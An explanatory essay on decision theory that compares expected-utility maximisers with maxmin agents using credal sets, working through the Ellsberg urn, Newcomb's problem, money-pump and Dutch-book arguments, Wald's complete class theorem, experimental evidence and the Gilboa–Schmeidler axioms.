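# Can one decision theory cover both expected-utility maximisers and agents that maximise minimum expected utility?

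## Two kinds of agent and what it means to cover both

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they do not know what their options will lead to. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, a company or a computer program. The standard account is expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put in its modern form in 1944 and Leonard Savage extended in 1954 to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. On this account, a rational agent has a single probability distribution over the ways the world might be and picks the option with the highest average utility under that distribution.

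Other agents use a set of distributions rather than a single one. They score each option by its lowest expected utility across the set and pick the option with the highest score. The two kinds of agent place different bets on the same urn. Whether one theory can cover both in every environment they might face depends on how the two rules work and on what "cover" means.

### Expected utility

A decision problem has states, outcomes and acts. A state is one way the world might be, described in enough detail to determine the outcome of each act. An outcome is what the agent ends up with. An act is a function from states to outcomes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a cook is deciding whether to crack one more egg, which may be rotten, into an omelette. The states are "fresh" and "rotten". Cracking the egg yields a large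 omelette if it is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten, while leaving it out yields a small omelette in both states.

A utility function u attaches a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. Let the large omelette be worth 10, the small one 6 and the ruined one 0. If the cook gives the egg a 0.8 chance of being fresh, cracking it has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, against a certain 6 for leaving it out. In general, for an act f and a probability distribution p,

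E_p[u(f)] = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)), summed over all states s,

and the agent picks the act for which this number is highest. The cook's decision flips once the chance of a fresh egg drops below 0.6. The scale does not matter: one can multiply every utility by the same positive number, or add the same number to each, and the ranking of acts stays as it was, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit put the same days in the same order.

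### Credal sets and the worst case

The calculation requires a probability for the egg, and the cook may have no good basis for choosing one. The cook might say only that it lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Economists call this condition ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable risk from uncertainty that has no numerical probability.

A credal set represents such a belief. It is a closed, convex set C of probability distributions. Convex means that if two distributions belong to the set, so does every weighted average of them. Closed means that the set includes its own boundary, so that some member of it actually yields the lowest expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, gave axioms for the rule that scores each act by that lowest value:

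choose f to maximise the minimum, over all p in C, of E_p[u(f)].

This is maxmin expected utility, and an agent that follows it is a maxmin agent. For the cook, the expected utility of cracking the egg ranges from 5 to 9, so cracking it scores 5. The small omelette scores 6, so the cook chooses it and doesn't crack the egg.

Whether C is convex makes no difference to the choice. Expected utility under an average of two distributions lies between the expected utilities under each, so adding averages to the set never lowers the minimum, though adding other distributions can. If C has one member p, the rule becomes "maximise E_p[u(f)]", which is expected-utility maximisation. If C contains every distribution, the lowest expected utility of an act is its utility in the worst state. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, treats these two cases, expected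 utility and complete ignorance, as the extremes of one model.

Troffaes also compares the maxmin agent to a player in a game against nature, where nature picks the distribution in C that hurts the player most. But the agent finds the minimum expected utility separately for each act, and the worst distribution for one act may be the best for another. A maxmin agent therefore need not believe that any particular bad distribution is the true one.

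### The Ellsberg urn

We could not tell which kind of agent the cook is by watching them leave the egg out, because an expected utility maximiser who put the chance that the egg was fresh at 0.55 would do the same. Daniel Ellsberg devised bets that distinguish the two kinds, and presented them in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) as a challenge to Savage's version of expected utility theory.

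An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and a winning bet pays $100. The chance of black, b, may be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of yellow is 2/3 − b.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | b | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 | 1 |
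| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Between red and black, the common choice is red. Between red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow, the common choice is black-or-yellow.

No single probability distribution yields both strict preferences. Suppose an agent maximises expected utility under some probabilities for the three colours and prefers $100 to nothing. If it prefers red to black, then p(red) > p(black). If it prefers black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, then p(black) + p(yellow) > p(red) + p(yellow). Subtracting p(yellow) from both sides gives p(black) > p(red), which contradicts the first inequality. The proof doesn't use the number of red balls or anything else about how much the agent values money, so neither an odd guess about the urn nor an odd utility function can explain both preferences.

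A maxmin agent whose credal set lets b run from 0 to 2/3 has both preferences. If $100 has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, each bet's score is its lowest chance of winning. Red scores 1/3 and black scores 0, because the urn may contain no black balls. Black-or-yellow scores 2/3 and red-or-yellow scores 1/3, because the urn may contain no yellow balls. A narrower range for b gives the same preferences as long as 1/3 is strictly inside it. With b between 0.3 and 0.4, for example, red beats black by 0.33 to 0.3, and black-or-yellow beats red-or-yellow by 0.67 to 0.6.

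The pattern violates Savage's sure-thing principle, the axiom that a preference between two acts should not depend on what they yield in states where they yield the same. Red and black both pay nothing on yellow. If both paid $100 on yellow instead, they would become red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow, so a person who prefers red to black ought to prefer red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow. People switch because the extra $100 on yellow turns black into a bet with a known chance of winning and red into a bet with an unknown one.

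Ellsberg relied on hypothetical questions and claimed that many "otherwise reasonable people" do not even wish to conform to Savage's axioms in such cases. Later experiments confirmed the tendency, according to a survey by Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, but it is not universal. People tend to prefer betting on the unknown urn if it may hold ten colours instead of two. Ellsberg described his subjects as giving bad outcomes somewhat more weight than their own best estimates warranted, not as expecting the worst. This is a milder attitude than the maxmin formula implies with the widest possible credal set.

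### Other rules for the same uncertainty

The Hurwicz rule, which goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, leaves room for attitudes between caution and optimism. It ranks options by a fixed weighted average of their lowest and highest expected utility over the credal set:

α × (lowest) + (1 − α) × (highest), with α between 0 and 1.

At α = 1 this is maxmin expected utility. (Some writers put α on the best case instead, so their α corresponds to 1 − α here.) With the full credal set for the urn, red scores 1/3 and black scores (1 − α) × 2/3, so the agent prefers red exactly when α is above 1/2. The other pair of bets has the same threshold. Below 1/2 both preferences reverse, and the agent prefers the bets with unknown probabilities. No maxmin agent can have both of these reversed preferences, whatever its credal set, because one requires b to be above 1/3 throughout the set and the other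 requires it to be below 1/3 throughout.

Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret over C is smallest. Regret is the gap between the value that a stated benchmark would obtain and the value the agent obtains. Here the benchmark, for each distribution in C, is the best option available under that distribution. Savage suggested a version that compares states one at a time, which results when C contains every distribution. Gilboa and Schmeidler distinguish that criterion from their own, and the two differ on the urn. An agent choosing between red and black risks a regret of 1/3 by taking red, if all 60 balls are black, and the same regret by taking black, if none are. The same tie appears in the other pair, so minimax regret leaves the agent indifferent where Ellsberg's subjects had firm preferences.

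A coin-toss example from Troffaes makes the rules easier to compare. The chance of heads is between 0.28 and 0.7, and the agent must choose one of six options. The payoffs are from Troffaes, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

| Option | Utility on heads | Utility on tails | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
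| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 | 1.95 |

An expected utility maximiser takes option 2 if it puts the chance of heads below 0.4, option 3 if between 0.4 and 2/3, and option 1 if above 2/3. The maxmin agent takes option 5. No expected utility maximiser would do this, because at every chance of heads either option 2 or option 3 is worth at least 2.4. So a maxmin agent is not just an expected utility maximiser with a pessimistic distribution. The difference is smaller if the agent may randomise. Taking option 3 with chance 0.8 and option 2 with chance 0.2 is worth 2.4 on either heads or tails. The maxmin agent prefers that mixture to option 5, and an expected utility maximiser who puts the chance of heads at exactly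 0.4 has no better choice.

A Hurwicz agent takes option 5 if α is above 5/6, option 3 if α is between 1/7 and 5/6, and option 2 if α is below 1/7. A minimax-regret agent also takes option 5 from the full list, with a largest regret of 0.53 against 0.60, but its choice between options 3 and 5 depends on other options that it would not take. If only options 3 and 5 are available, their largest regrets are 0.07 and 0.35, so the agent takes option 3.

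An agent can also leave some pairs of options unranked. Under the unanimity rule, which Hill discusses, an agent prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every distribution in the agent's credal set. Troffaes works through an example with a closely related criterion, maximality, which leaves the agent with a shortlist of options 1, 2, 3 and 5. In the three-colour urn, unanimity ranks neither pair of bets, so it doesn't rule out any of them.

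### Policies, and environments that respond to them

In all these examples the agent makes one choice and gets one outcome, but many agents act repeatedly and learn things in between. A policy is a plan that assigns an action to every history the agent might observe. A bettor who will hear whether the ball is yellow before choosing between two bets has four policies, because there are two possible announcements and two possible responses to each. Policies can replace single acts in every formula above, and the benchmark for regret can also be a policy.

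Troffaes also assumes act-state independence, meaning that the uncertain facts do not depend on what the agent decides. The urn fits this assumption because its contents are the same whatever anyone bets. Many ordinary environments do not fit it, because actions have effects, but they still respond only to the actions the agent takes. A policy-dependent environment responds to the agent's policy or program, which can include what the agent would have done in situations that never happen.

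The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which William Newcomb devised and Nozick (1969) introduced to philosophers in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. An excellent predictor has already set up the boxes. In Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, it put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only box B. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Newcomb’s Problem* put the predictor's accuracy at 99% and add that the choice does not cause the contents to change.

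Utility here is proportional to money. If the agent treats the contents of box B as a state independent of its choice, taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever probability it gives to the million. The expected utility maximiser therefore takes both, as does a maxmin agent with any credal set. If the agent instead evaluates policies and lets the contents vary with the policy, taking only box B is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Both kinds of agent then take only box B. A maxmin agent unsure whether the predictor's accuracy is 90% or 99% also takes only box B, because its worst case is $900,000 for that choice and $11,000 for taking both.

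Newcomb's problem thus arises whether an agent uses one probability distribution or many. Deciding how to handle ambiguity doesn't settle which boxes the agent should take, because that depends on what it holds fixed while comparing its policies. The predictor is rather fanciful when the agent is human, but it need not be when the agent is a computer program, since a predictor that has the source code of a deterministic program can sometimes run a copy.

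### Three senses of covering an agent

A theory may cover an agent in three senses. It can represent the agent's choices (representation), permit them as rational (permission), or prescribe what the agent should do in every environment (guidance). Much of the disagreement over whether one theory can cover both kinds of agent comes from confusing these senses.

A formula represents an agent's preferences if the agent weakly prefers f to g exactly when f scores at least as high as g. The maxmin formula covers both kinds of agent in this sense, with a one-member credal set for the expected utility maximiser and a larger set for Ellsberg's subjects. But some kinds of representation require very little of an agent's preferences. By a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), any complete and transitive ranking of finitely many options has a utility function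 that represents it, since the options can be numbered from worst to best. A representation is informative only to the extent that its formula rules some agents out, which is why axioms such as Gilboa and Schmeidler's matter. Even an informative representation may not explain the choice. As Hill points out, a narrow credal set could reflect firmer beliefs or a greater tolerance for uncertainty, and the maxmin formula does not distinguish between them.

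Permission concerns whether the choice is a mistake. An economist can model a gambler's errors perfectly and still regard them as errors. Anyone who defends expected utility as a norm must call the Ellsberg preferences irrational, which Hill notes some people find drastic. Under a more permissive theory, both the maxmin agent and the expected utility maximiser would be rational. How permissive the theory should be depends partly on what a preference is. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, an agent that must bet on red or black automatically has a preference between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better. On that view, an agent may have made no such judgement, and the gaps that the unanimity rule leaves could be rational.

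Someone who has to choose a bet on the urn gets little help from being told that either bet is permissible. To guide that choice, a theory must answer questions that it can leave open if it only represents agents or identifies permissible options: which credal set to start from, how to choose when the rule permits several options, what to hold fixed when the environment depends on the policy, and what to do when the agent doesn't have time to compute the minimum.

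If a theory is meant to guide choice, that also limits how it could cover both agents. No consistent theory can require the same agent, with the same information, both to be indifferent between red and black and to prefer red. A theory might take each agent's credal set as given, so that agents with different sets receive different instructions, but it would then give no guidance on which set to adopt. Alternatively, it might derive the set from the evidence. It would then sometimes require a single distribution and sometimes many, so an agent that always used one, or always used many, would sometimes be wrong.

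## The view that expected utility is already the single theory

Those who think expected utility theory needs no extension give two separate arguments. Some hold that the maxmin agent makes a mistake, so a theory of rational choice need not cover it. Others point out that, in any single problem, a maxmin agent who can toss a coin and abide by the result will choose something that an expected utility maximiser could also have chosen. If so, there may be nothing extra to cover.

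### The sure-thing principle

The charge of error begins with Savage's sure-thing principle, by which an agent choosing between two acts should ignore the states in which they yield the same outcome. Defenders of the principle argue that an agent that prefers red to black in the three-colour urn has the same reason to prefer red-or-yellow to black-or-yellow. If the ball is yellow, red and black pay the same, and so do red-or-yellow and black-or-yellow, so the choice within either pair makes no difference. If the ball is not yellow, red-or-yellow pays exactly what red pays, and black-or-yellow exactly what black pays. Ellsberg's subjects can accept these claims about payoffs, but they must deny that the conclusion about preference follows from them.

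That step is sound if the agent can value a bet on yellow and not-yellow separately and add the results. Expected utility is a sum over states, so the yellow term is the same on both sides and cancels. A minimum of such sums doesn't separate this way. With the widest credal set, the worst distribution for a bet on black is the one on which all 60 unknown balls are yellow. Once yellow also pays $100, that distribution no longer lowers the bet's expected utility.

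Defenders of the principle reply that an agent never receives both prizes. A sauce can improve a dish because people eat both at once, but only one ball comes out of the urn, so a prize on yellow cannot improve a prize on black. The maxmin agent can answer that the prize on yellow improves its knowledge of the odds, which is what it cares about. Appealing to the principle then just restates the disagreement, so its defenders need an argument that doesn't assume it.

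### Money pumps and Dutch books

Coherence arguments are meant to supply one by showing that an agent with inconsistent preferences harms itself by its own standards. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* starts with a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Holding a slice of mushroom, the diner pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps pineapple for onion and onion for mushroom at no charge. The diner now has the original slice and one penny less. This is called a money pump. The diner has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy (here, refusing every trade) would have done strictly better.

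The argument assumes that the diner prefers more money to less, as Arbital acknowledges, and that the diner decides on each trade without looking ahead. Even if both assumptions hold, the argument rules out only circular preferences. A maxmin agent has none, because it gives each option a number and ranks options by those numbers.

Dutch book arguments concern beliefs. Suppose an agent will buy or sell $1 tickets on the three-colour urn at fixed prices of 25 cents for black, 25 cents for yellow, and 67 cents for a ticket that pays on either. A bookmaker buys the first two tickets from the agent for 50 cents and sells it the third for 67. The agent's payouts on the tickets it sold equal its winnings on the ticket it bought, so it loses 17 cents whichever ball is drawn. An agent can rule out every such sure loss only if its prices obey the laws of probability.

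The weak point here is the assumption that the agent will buy or sell a bet at the same price. A maxmin agent that thinks between 24 and 36 of the 90 balls are black will pay at most 27 cents for a ticket on black and will not sell one for less than 40. Once it has sold that ticket for 40 cents, it will sell a ticket on yellow for 27, because the two uncertainties cancel. It then receives 67 cents for the pair, which is exactly what it will pay for the combined ticket, so the bookmaker makes no profit. In general, a maxmin agent that scores its whole position accepts only trades that do not lower the score, and any sure loss would lower it. This protects the agent as long as its credal set stays the same between trades. New information between trades raises the separate problem of dynamic consistency.

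A maxmin agent can end up with less than it could have had, even if it doesn't lose money outright. Suppose a second urn holds only black and yellow balls, the chance of drawing black is anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4, and utility is proportional to money. Someone offers the agent either $4 or a ticket that pays $10 if the ball is black. The ticket's lowest expected value is $2.50, so the agent takes the $4. It then gets an unexpected second offer, of $4 or a ticket that pays $10 if the same ball is yellow, and again takes the $4. The agent ends up with $8, but the two tickets together would have paid $10 for certain.

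No expected utility maximiser with the same attitude to money would refuse both tickets, since the chance of black would have to be both at most 0.4 and at least 0.6. This counts against the maxmin agent, but less than it seems to, because an expected utility maximiser who dislikes risk enough would also refuse both. If x dollars have utility ln(1 + x) and half the balls are known to be black, it takes $4 instead of the ticket both times (expected utility 1.61 against 1.20, then 2.20 against 2.16). Both agents would have taken both tickets if they had known that the second offer was coming. The example shows that an agent following either rule can lose money by ignoring later offers.

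The theorems people cite don't close this gap. *There are no coherence theorems* reviews the results that go by that name, starting with von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and argues that none of them states that an agent must be representable as an expected utility maximiser or else be liable to pursue dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent is representable in this way if and only if its preferences satisfy certain axioms. Showing that violating an axiom does any damage takes a further argument. *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* sets out the usual one, which it traces to McClennen, Cubitt and Gustafsson, that an agent that violates the axioms is disposed to make sequences of choices guaranteed to leave it worse off than it could have been. But von Neumann and Morgenstern's options are lotteries with known probabilities, so even if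 this argument succeeded completely, it would leave open how to choose when the probabilities are unknown.

Agents that leave some options unranked face a different objection. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that incomplete preferences do lead to a dominated strategy, and that such an agent could do better by its original preferences if it committed in advance to a more complete set. If so, an agent that follows the unanimity rule would have a reason to fill in its gaps, but it could use either the maxmin rule or a single distribution to do so. Whenever one option is better under every distribution in the credal set, its lowest expected utility is also higher, so the maxmin ranking keeps every preference that the unanimity rule had.

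### Wald's complete class theorem

The second argument for expected utility rests on a theorem that the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1947, not on any claim that the maxmin agent is making a mistake. Suppose there are finitely many states and options, and the agent may randomise among the options with any probabilities it chooses. Then every choice that is not dominated (no other choice does better in every state) maximises expected utility under at least one probability distribution over the states.

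In the proof, each option is a point whose coordinates are its utilities in each state. Randomising between options fills in the space between their points, so the available choices form a convex set. The points that beat a choice f in every state form another convex set, and if f is undominated, the two sets don't overlap. A hyperplane (a line if there are two states, a plane if there are three) can therefore separate them. The direction perpendicular to it gives each state a weight. No weight is negative, so the weights can be scaled to add up to 1 and read as probabilities. Under those probabilities, no available choice has higher expected utility than f.

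A maxmin choice is never dominated, because a choice that did better in every state would have a higher minimum. So a maxmin choice is also best under some single distribution, and that distribution can come from the agent's own credal set C. Under the same conditions,

max over f of (min over p in C of E_p[u(f)]) = min over p in C of (max over f of E_p[u(f)]).

The distribution p* that attains the right-hand side is called the least favourable prior, because an agent who knew that p* was correct would have the least to gain. Under p*, no choice is worth more than V, the common value of the two sides. The maxmin choice is worth at least V under every distribution in C, including p*, so it is worth exactly V under p* and maximises expected utility under that distribution. In the coin-toss example from Troffaes, the maxmin choice was the mixture worth 2.4 whether the coin landed heads or tails,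 and the least favourable prior put the chance of heads at 0.4.

Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, applied Wald's theorem to ambiguity and concluded that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility but always chooses as an expected utility maximiser would. This holds even for Wald's own minimax rule, which guards against the worst state.

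The Ellsberg choices seem to refute this view only if the agent cannot randomise. In a version with two urns, one holds 49 white and 51 red balls, and the other holds 100 balls that are green or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent may bet on white, green or yellow. An expected utility maximiser never bets on white, because the chances of green and yellow add up to 1, so one of them is at least 50%. A maxmin agent with a wide credal set bets on white. But Howard Raiffa observed in 1961 that the agent can toss a fair coin and bet on green if it lands heads and yellow if it lands tails. This gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the colour of the ball, which is better than the 49% chance from betting on white.

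Raiffa's hedge requires the agent to commit itself to the result of the coin toss. Once the coin has landed heads, the agent holds a bet on green with an unknown chance of winning and would rather bet on white, so it may toss again or switch to white. An agent that foresees this and cannot commit itself gains nothing from the toss. The hedge also depends on how the agent scores a randomised choice. If it first calculates the chance of winning for each colour of ball, it gets 50% both times, so the minimum is 50%. If it first finds the minimum for each side of the coin, it gets 0 for green and 0 for yellow (with the widest credal set), which average to 0. Wald's theorem requires the first procedure.

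Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested how people respond to the hedge. Each student in their laboratory made one bet on the two urns, for $10. Some sessions offered a fourth option, in which a coin toss after the draw decided between green and yellow. The experimenters carried out the result, so students did not have to hold themselves to it. Some students first watched two videos. One explained that following the coin wins half the time whatever the colour of the ball, and the other explained that neither side of the coin has a known chance of winning.

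| Options | Bet on white, no videos | Bet on white, both videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White, green, yellow | 45% (26 of 58) | 58% (35 of 60) |
| White, green, yellow, coin | 37% (20 of 54) | 23% (13 of 56) |

After both videos, far fewer students bet on white when the coin was available than when it was not. Kuzmics and colleagues take this as support for theories of ambiguity aversion, because reflection moved people towards white when such theories permit it and away from white when they do not. The evidence is only suggestive. The rise from 45% to 58% could be chance, the fall from 37% to 23% is borderline (p = 0.057), and the researchers thought of comparing the two rows only after seeing the data. The 23% who still bet on white with the coin available fit neither theory. Still, most of those who saw the videos and had no coin made a choice that no expected utility maximiser would make.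 The equivalence that Kuzmics proved applies to agents that can commit, and many people apparently can't, or don't trust an imaginary coin.

### One problem or several

Even for an agent that can commit, Wald's theorem supplies a distribution for each problem, but not necessarily the same one for different problems. In the urn example with the $4 offers, taking $4 over the ticket on black is optimal only if the chance of black is at most 0.4, and the least favourable priors for that offer run from 0.25 to 0.4. Taking $4 over the ticket on yellow is optimal only if the chance of black is at least 0.6, and the least favourable priors run from 0.6 to 0.75. Randomising doesn't help, since each offer includes only one of the two tickets. An observer who saw just one of these choices could model the agent as an expected utility maximiser, but one who saw both could do so only if the agent's beliefs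 about the urn changed with the offer.

If the agent treats the two offers as a single problem, it again behaves like an expected utility maximiser. It takes both tickets, which guarantees it $10, and this choice maximises expected utility for any probability of black between 0.4 and 0.6. So the claim that a maxmin agent is really an expected utility maximiser depends on how its choices are divided into problems.

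People differ on this too. Experimenters often ask a subject several questions and pay out on one picked at random, so a subject who considers all the answers together can hedge across them. In *Randomize at your own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2021) estimate that about half of their ambiguity-averse subjects combined their choices in this way. The way a market arranges trading can also lead investors to combine their choices. An ambiguity-averse investor who knows the price of an asset may refuse to buy or sell over a wide range of prices, which no expected utility maximiser would do. In *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty*, Greinecker and Kuzmics (2020) show that this difference disappears when investors trade through limit orders (standing instructions to trade at a stated price or better), because they then choose a plan for all prices at once.

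Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, tested whether a single belief could explain many choices by the same person. Their 154 subjects repeatedly divided a budget among three assets at different prices. Each asset paid out in one of three states. The second state had a known chance of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in unknown proportion. Suppose a subject buys more of the second asset than of any other even though the first is cheaper, and later does the same even though the third is cheaper. An expected utility maximiser could make the first choice only if it put the first state's chance below 1/3, and the second only if it put the third state's chance below 1/3. It could not make both choices, because the two chances must add up to 2/3.

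The researchers measured each subject's distance from a theory by how much of every budget they had to disregard before the choices fitted it. By this measure, expected utility did about as well as in a matching experiment where all the chances were known, which supports its defenders. But only 28.6% of subjects came within 10% of a perfect fit to expected utility, compared with 68.2% for the broad class of theories with several distributions. The figure was 50% when the researchers used the better of two models for each subject, one related to the Hurwicz rule and the other requiring a single distribution but not expected utility. Dembo and colleagues warn against using any one model to describe everybody.

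### Choosing a successor

*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues for expected utility without relying on money or bookmakers. It starts from the idea that an agent should keep behaving as it does if given the choice. The post models the agent as a retiring leader who must appoint a successor. The successor will face one of several scenarios, and the leader knows the probability of each. A scenario is an ordered list of lotteries, one for each action, and each lottery assigns known probabilities to a finite set of outcomes.

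The theorem needs two axioms. Consequentialism, in the post's sense, means that the agent's behaviour in a scenario depends only on the list of lotteries. Reflective stability means that if some candidate would produce the same outcome probabilities as the leader in every scenario, the leader must appoint a successor who leads to the same overall probabilities as that candidate would. Appointing a successor is itself a scenario, because each candidate amounts to a lottery that averages what the candidate would bring about across the scenarios.

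The main step of the proof is that a stable leader cannot reject a shift from apples to pears in one scenario and a shift from pears to apples in another. Suppose a leader chooses an apple over a pear in scenario 1, but in scenario 2 chooses a half chance of a pear over a half chance of an apple, with nothing otherwise. Suppose also that the two scenarios are equally likely and that the leader can appoint one of two candidates. The first is the leader's twin, who would bring about an apple with probability 1/2, a pear with probability 1/4 and nothing with probability 1/4. The second always chooses the apple or the chance of one, and would bring about an apple with probability 3/4 and nothing with probability 1/4. Stability requires the leader to appoint the twin.

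In the next case, every action in scenario 2 gives a half chance of an apple. The first candidate now tosses a fair coin between the apple and the pear in scenario 1, and the second is the leader's twin. Averaging again gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 for the first candidate, and 3/4 and 1/4 for the second. The leader faces the same list as before, so consequentialism requires the same appointment. But stability now requires the second candidate, so no leader can satisfy both.

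The rest of the proof resembles that of Wald's theorem. For every scenario, the proof uses an arrow from the lottery the leader chooses to each other lottery it could have brought about. The first step shows that no two arrows point in opposite directions. A similar construction shows that the arrows form a convex set, so a hyperplane separates them from their reversals. The direction perpendicular to the hyperplane assigns a number to each outcome. These numbers are the leader's utilities, because its choice always has the highest average of them. Further directions settle any ties. Conversely, an expected utility maximiser is reflectively stable, because a twin that does best in each scenario also does best on average.

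The proof depends on Consequentialism more than the axiom's name suggests. Under the axiom, the leader sees only the averaged lotteries and cannot tell which candidate is its twin. A leader that could recognise its twin could appoint it every time, whatever its preferences, and would be stable without maximising anything. The axiom also stops an agent from caring how an outcome comes about unless the outcome's description includes this. If descriptions include actions, some of the scenarios the proof relies on become impossible, such as one in which keeping a promise leads with certainty to a broken promise.

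A more basic difficulty is that the post's setup includes only known probabilities, so it leaves out ambiguity. When all the distributions in a credal set agree on the chances, an option's lowest expected utility is its expected utility, so a maxmin agent that breaks ties in the required way satisfies both axioms. The agent could still prefer red to black and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow in Ellsberg's urn, because a bet on black has no known probability and so can't appear in any scenario. The theorem therefore does not apply to the Ellsberg choices, which the post dismisses as human irrationality.

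If the setup includes such bets, a maxmin leader may not choose an agent like itself. Suppose a fair coin decides which of the two $4 offers the successor will face. The leader's twin would take $4 either way. A candidate who always takes the ticket has a half chance of $10 whatever the colour of the ball, which is worth $5, so the maxmin leader appoints that candidate. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, used this wider setting, with decision trees that contain both uncertain states and known chances. He derived the sure-thing principle from the requirement that behaviour be consistent between a tree and its branches. The maxmin leader violates that requirement because it would plan to take either ticket but then refuse whichever one it was offered. The best remaining case for expected utility as the only theory therefore depends on whether a rational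 agent must approve in advance of the choices it will later make.

Stability may not single out one kind of agent anyway. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* asks whether expected utility maximisation is only one of several patterns that reinforce themselves once a mind adopts them. Its example of another is an economy. A person who cares a great deal about some event spends money preparing for it, and so has less influence if the event doesn't happen. Adding a chance of the event therefore changes what the economy favours even when the event doesn't occur, whereas an expected utility maximiser's preferences would not change in this way. Yet economies become more capable over time. The example is tentative because the post's author knows of no mathematical account of how an economy would protect itself from invaders and thieves, but the author also knows of none for how an expected utility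 maximiser would keep its own parts from acquiring new goals.

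## Weaker axioms that admit both kinds of agent

Many economists who work on ambiguity keep nearly all the axioms behind expected utility and weaken only the one that Ellsberg's subjects violate. Expected utility maximisers still satisfy the weaker axioms, because any agent that obeys an axiom also obeys a weaker version of it. Maxmin agents satisfy them too. Gilboa and Schmeidler published the central theorem of this approach in 1989, and later work has extended the approach to more kinds of agent.

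### The axioms

The theorem uses a setting that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963. In each state s, an act f yields a lottery f(s) with known probabilities. A constant act yields the same lottery in every state, so nothing about it is ambiguous. Acts can be mixtures of other acts. In each state s, the mixture αf + (1 − α)g yields f(s) with probability α and g(s) with probability 1 − α. Raiffa's coin toss is an even mixture of a bet on green and a bet on yellow. Because the setting evaluates mixtures state by state, as Wald's theorem requires, it in effect assumes that the agent can commit to the toss.

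In the table, f ≽ g means the agent finds f at least as good as g, f ≻ g means it strictly prefers f to g, and f ~ g means it is indifferent between them. The weights α and β lie strictly between 0 and 1.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak order | f ≽ g or g ≽ f; if f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h | The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive |
| Certainty independence | For any constant act h, f ≻ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≻ αg + (1 − α)h | Mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was |
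| Continuity | If f ≻ g and g ≻ h, then αf + (1 − α)h ≻ g and g ≻ βf + (1 − β)h for some α and β | A small enough chance of a much better or much worse act does not reverse a strict preference |
| Monotonicity | If f(s) ≽ g(s) in every state s, then f ≽ g | An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall |
| Uncertainty aversion | If f ~ g, then αf + (1 − α)g ≽ f | The agent never objects to hedging between two equally good acts |
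| Non-degeneracy | f ≻ g for some f and g | The agent cares about something |

The standard independence axiom, which Anscombe and Aumann used to derive expected utility, is certainty independence without the restriction to constant acts. The urn that holds only black and yellow balls, with a chance of black anywhere from 1/4 to 3/4, shows what the restriction does. If a winning ticket has utility 1, the maxmin agent values a ticket on either colour at 1/4, so it is indifferent between them. When each ticket is mixed half and half with a ticket on black, the ticket on black is still worth 1/4, but the ticket on yellow becomes a bet that wins half the time whatever the colour of the ball, which is worth 1/2. The agent now prefers the second mixture, and full independence forbids this change from indifference to preference. If each ticket is instead mixed half and half with a constant act worth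 1/2, both mixtures are worth 3/8 and the agent remains indifferent, because a constant act cannot hedge against the colour of the ball.

Gilboa and Schmeidler object that full independence does not allow for hedging. They also suggest that people can picture a mixture with a constant act more easily than a mixture with an arbitrary one, and so are less likely to reverse a preference when they consider such a mixture.

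### How preferences determine a credal set

By the theorem, an agent satisfies the first five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and a non-empty credal set C such that

f ≽ g exactly when the minimum over C of E_p[u(f)] is at least the minimum over C of E_p[u(g)].

If the agent also satisfies non-degeneracy, its preferences determine C uniquely. They determine u up to the choice of zero and unit.

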